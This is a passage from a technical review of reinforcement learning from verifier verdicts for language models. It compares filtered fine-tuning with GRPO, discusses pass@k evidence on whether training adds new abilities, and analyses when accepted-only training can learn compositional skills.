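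The filtered arms drew 192 samples per prompt, once, from the starting model. GRPO drew 64 samples in each of 300 steps, for a total of 19,200. Filtering used the same total on the easy and mixed sets, but only 14,016 samples on the curated set. Chaudhry tuned the filtered method over 27 runs but did not tune GRPO. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. The starting model scored 67.3%.

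| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on every set. Before any training, Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would close most of that gap. Instead, filtered fine-tuning did 2.7 points worse on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones. Re-evaluating the same model on another machine could move its score by as much as 2.3 points, so this difference is small, but it doesn't support the prediction.

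The curation rule may suit GRPO better. It removed 20 of the 34 hard prompts because the model had failed all eight attempts at each. With 192 samples, however, the model had solved 95 of the 100 mixed prompts at least once, so filtered fine-tuning lost hard problems it could have used. GRPO gained nothing from curation either, since it already selects its own prompts. On the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight samples got the same verdict rose during training from under 30% to between 61% and 70%.

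Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed set came from hard problems, where it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the starting model. No filtered one-round arm exceeded 29.7% on these problems. Chaudhry kept every correct sample, which helps explain the gap, because hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples (7%). A cap of ten samples per problem, as in ReST-EM, could have raised that share to nearly a third. GRPO samples hard and easy prompts equally often and gives a rare success a large advantage.

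The three-round arm recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the curated prompts. It refreshed its samples 3 times, compared with 300 times for GRPO. It also took more training steps than the one-round arm, so fresher samples may not explain the whole gain. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of failed samples, more frequent refreshing, a higher learning rate and more samples. Xiong and colleagues refreshed at every iteration and used thousands of times as many problems, which is probably why their filtered method came so much closer to GRPO.

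Two checks support GRPO's lead. First, GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Doubling the limit at test time widened its lead on the curated prompts to 15.0 points. Second, in a single run, GRPO with random rewards lowered accuracy to 47.7%, so GRPO needed the verifier's verdicts on this task, unlike in the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

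### Why training favours easy solutions

An ideal round keeps the proportions among accepted solutions, but gradient steps usually don't. Suppose a model chooses between three approaches: a common correct one (30%), a rare correct one (10%) and a wrong one (60%). A small step along the gradient of the pass rate changes the score behind each probability by an amount proportional to

probability × (verdict − pass rate)

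For the two correct approaches, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The more common approach gains three times as much, so the ratio between the two approaches, which started at 3 to 1, keeps growing.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further cause. It models a solution as a path through a tree. An easy path uses only likely steps, while a hard path needs at least one unlikely step. Each type of question comes in many versions, and the model's choice of path can't depend on the version. The easy path solves most versions, so it gets a higher average score. In one example, the easy path succeeds 73% of the time and a hard path 13%. Even the ideal graded rule would then multiply the ratio of the easy path's probability to the hard path's by 5.5 every round. The paper proves that REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO without a penalty for moving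 away from the starting model, and accepted-only training all eventually drive the hard paths' probability towards zero. The model then loses the ability to solve any version that only a hard path can solve.

They also argue that accepted-only training widens the gap between easy and hard paths more than REINFORCE does, because its gradient contains an extra factor of 1 + log p. That factor appears only if training also adjusts which samples the model draws. Ordinary fine-tuning treats its samples as fixed, so in their setting its gradient is the same as REINFORCE's. Both methods still widen the gap, but the extra factor is no reason to expect accepted-only training to widen it more.

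Bu and colleagues analyse two corrections. One discards samples whose path the model already takes often enough, and the other adds the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows, in percent, where the model's paths went in a small simulation.

| Training | Valid easy paths | Valid hard paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
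| Accepted samples only | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Discarding common paths | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 |

Both corrections preserved variety, keeping easy and hard paths at about 3 to 1, but they sacrificed much reliability, since 33% to 37% of all paths were still invalid. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models. In one real test, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a small penalty to GRPO left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

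### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues used that test in the best-known argument that training on verdicts only makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In a training run they carried out themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

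All six algorithms tested left pass@1 more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the starting model as the starting model's own more likely answers. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k tested.

More recent runs show the same crossover. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. None of Chaudhry's arms raised pass@64 either, but the starting model already solved 98% of the problems within 64 attempts, so there was almost no room for a gain. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. A small net change can therefore hide many gains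 and losses, though some of these will occur by chance.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call these two stages discovery and sharpening. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cites ProRL, a long training run that kept extending the range of solvable problems on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. Among filtered methods, ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k tested, whereas the self-judged loop in *Mind the Gap* lowered it at large k.

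The trillion-parameter result doesn't settle the matter, because the paper still describes pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" and the discovery stage as unlocking abilities that were dormant in the pretrained model. When a solution failed to appear in 1,024 samples, whether the ability was dormant or missing depends partly on how those terms are defined.

The largest reported gain at high k came from combining a verifier's verdicts with solutions written by a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over five starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the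 model trained on these before GRPO began. Verdicts can reinforce only solutions that the model produces, so the teacher's solutions added information that no accept-or-reject verifier provides, though far less of it than ordinary training on a teacher's outputs.

### How much pass@k can show

A model's pass@k can fall without the model losing an ability. Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 20.5% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it needs ten times as many attempts on average. Any model that gives every text some probability will solve every problem at a large enough k. The pass@k curves of the original and trained models cross, so which model scores higher depends on the number of attempts as well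 as on ability.

Lucky guesses are another problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the crossover, but the samples are small.

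The starting model's more varied samples explain only part of its advantage over the trained model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, the trained model improved slightly but still fell behind.

Coverage at large k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and search help on exactly the problems a model solves only occasionally, and recommends reporting which of these the model can no longer solve after training. For a user who takes the first answer, a higher pass@1 is more useful than coverage at large k.

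Another objection is that counting solved problems doesn't show how the model solves them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and sorted the solutions by the expression's structure. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on and succeeded with structures that had not appeared in training. They take this as evidence that it had learned to reuse parts of solutions.

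### Combining old skills

This kind of reuse could reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose every step of a problem needs a skill that the model applies correctly half the time. The model solves a five-step problem 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from the verifier's verdicts, but it solves a 20-step problem only about once in a million attempts. If training on five-step problems raises the success rate of each skill to 95%, the model solves 20-step problems 36% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, yet pass@256 on the long problems rises from almost zero to almost 100%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and counts the result as a new ability.

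The calculation assumes that the model already knows how to chain the steps, but experiments suggest that models must be trained to do this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills separately did not teach models to combine them, while practising combined tasks taught both the skills and how to combine them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on combinations raised it to 42.6%. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of linked problems and tested it on chains of three. The model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems.

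In *OMEGA* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after training, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Supervised training on given solutions seems to generalize less well to new combinations than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the supervised model repeating combinations that were frequent in its training data. The comparison may not extend to filtered self-training, where the model learns from its own solutions.

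### When verdicts alone can teach a combination

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse accepted-only training in a model that already has a fixed set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. The result depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = (chance of acceptance if the model uses this skill here) / (chance of acceptance if it doesn't)

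Training makes the skill more common at that step if ρ is above 1 and less common if ρ is below 1. The token-level form of the update rule has the same condition.

Barzilai and colleagues assume that, throughout training, the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. They prove that the number of training steps needed then grows with the square of the solution's length and in proportion to 1 + 1/α. If each wrong step halves the chance of acceptance, α is at least 1 for a solution of any length, so learning is fast.

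In some problems, getting only some of the steps right barely raises the chance of a correct final answer. In a parity problem, the model sees a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of a hidden subset, choosing at each position whether to include the number. Any wrong subset gives the right product half the time, so a correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With d numbers and a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 numbers. The verifier judges every final answer correctly, but its verdicts contain almost no usable information about the individual steps.

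Success can also depend on how good the starting model is. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must write two digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" for either prompt but "2, 2" only for prompt 1. The model ignores the prompt and independently makes each digit a 1 with probability p. The verifier then accepts an output that starts with 1 with probability p and one that starts with 2 with probability (1 − p)/2, so starting with 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. Training reaches a perfect score if p begins above 1/3, but if p begins below 1/3, the model learns to write "2, 2" every time and scores only 50%.

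The trap in this example depends on pooling the accepted samples from both prompts. At p = 30%, only 27% of the digits in the pooled training set are 1s, so p falls. If the developer instead kept one accepted sample per prompt, prompt 2 would always contribute "1, 1" and the share of 1s would be 58%, so p would rise. Some failures of accepted-only training may therefore come from how developers build the training set, provided they draw enough samples to solve each hard prompt at least once.
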